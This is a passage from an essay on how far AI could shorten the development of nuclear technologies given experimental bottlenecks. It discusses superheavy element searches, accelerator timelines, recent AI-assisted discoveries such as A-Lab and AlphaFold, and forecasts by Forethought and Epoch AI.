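Running 55 copies of the experiment at once would work as well as a stronger beam, because the events are independent. But only about half a dozen laboratories in the world can do such experiments, and they would have to share the supply of rare isotopes. TASS's *ОИЯИ готовится получить новый химический элемент осенью 2026 года* (2026) describes preparations in Dubna, Russia, to search for element 119 by firing titanium at berkelium. The director of the institute there said in January that the project had taken more than four years to prepare. The berkelium decays, so the researchers would have only about half a year to use it once it arrived.

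New accelerators usually take more than a decade. The US government chose Michigan State University as the site for the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams in 2008, and experiments began there in 2022. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and circulated its first beams in 2008, even though the tunnel already existed.

These projects did not have to be finished as fast as physically possible. During the Second World War, the first large Hanford reactor was running less than a year after workers started building it in October 1943. Fermi's team assembled the first reactor in just over two weeks, after others had spent months producing the graphite and uranium. An AI with enough money, workers and robots might therefore build equipment much faster than today's laboratories do. Even the wartime projects took longer than a week, though, with governments supplying whatever the builders asked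 for.

### The measurements behind recent AI discoveries

Mathematics shows what AI can do when no experiments are needed. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that AI could improve the mathematical methods used in nuclear physics, such as ways to reduce the noise in lattice QCD, but much weaker evidence that it could find an unmeasured cross-section.

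DeepMind trained AlphaFold using an archive of about 170,000 protein structures that dates from 1971. A common estimate is that determining one structure costs around $100,000, so the whole archive would cost about $17 billion. The experimenters' time is easy to overlook because they finished this work before DeepMind trained the model.

At the A-Lab in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, AI software plans recipes, robots mix and heat powders, and X-rays are used to identify the products. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days. The laboratory's cyclotron would take over a year to detect 41 atoms of livermorium.

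Critics, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined the published X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The AI had predicted crystals in which each kind of atom has its own place. The critics thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made known compounds in which different atoms share the same places at random. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because automation sped up the experiments and a better reasoner might have interpreted the X-ray data correctly. But it also shows that an automated laboratory can produce wrong results faster than people can check them.

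It is not always clear how much an AI has contributed to a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but the time it spent on the problem is not a fair measure of how long the discovery took.

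In each of the scientific cases, people had already built the equipment or collected the data. Both are plentiful in biology, chemistry and the study of familiar nuclei, but not in the study of unfamiliar nuclear matter.

### Estimating development times

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would not hold AI back for long. It is mostly about training data. Today's systems need huge numbers of examples, but an AI that was very good at AI research might invent a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Forethought thinks AI companies could then collect enough data on most jobs within a few months.

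A system could plausibly learn many jobs by watching the people who already do them. Efficient learning helps less when the data do not exist. Two atoms of livermorium leave the production cross-section uncertain by a factor of several for any learner that lacks a theory good enough to supply the answer.

Forethought also argues that data problems could slow AI progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If a lack of data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the last. This is correct for a delay proportional to the length of the step, but a fixed delay limits how short the steps can get. If each step also requires a six-month experiment, the steps take 18, 12 and 9 months, and no later step can take less than six unless the AI shortens the experiment.

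The research organisation Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. Epoch AI thinks AI could plausibly improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but is less sure that new technology would follow so soon.

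It proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state their assumptions about the AIs (such as their number, speed and access to equipment), and estimate how long development would take. The only public example Epoch AI knows of is Damon Binder's study of energy production after the arrival of human-level AI. Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks.

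Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to show that such work can succeed. He calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky could also rely on chemists' measurements of how much energy the fuels released.

Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop a technology in a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they could not, researchers would at least know which extra abilities a superintelligence would need.

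This method would suit nuclear technology well. For a molten-salt reactor, researchers could list the cross-sections that still need measuring, the years of materials testing, and the time to make the fuel and build the plant, then ask how far AI could shorten each one. For a superheavy isotope with 184 neutrons, they could start from the count rates at Berkeley and Dubna, but they would first need to find a reaction that supplies enough neutrons, since none is known. For a femtoscale computer, they could not get past the first step, because nobody has precisely described one made of matter known to be stable.
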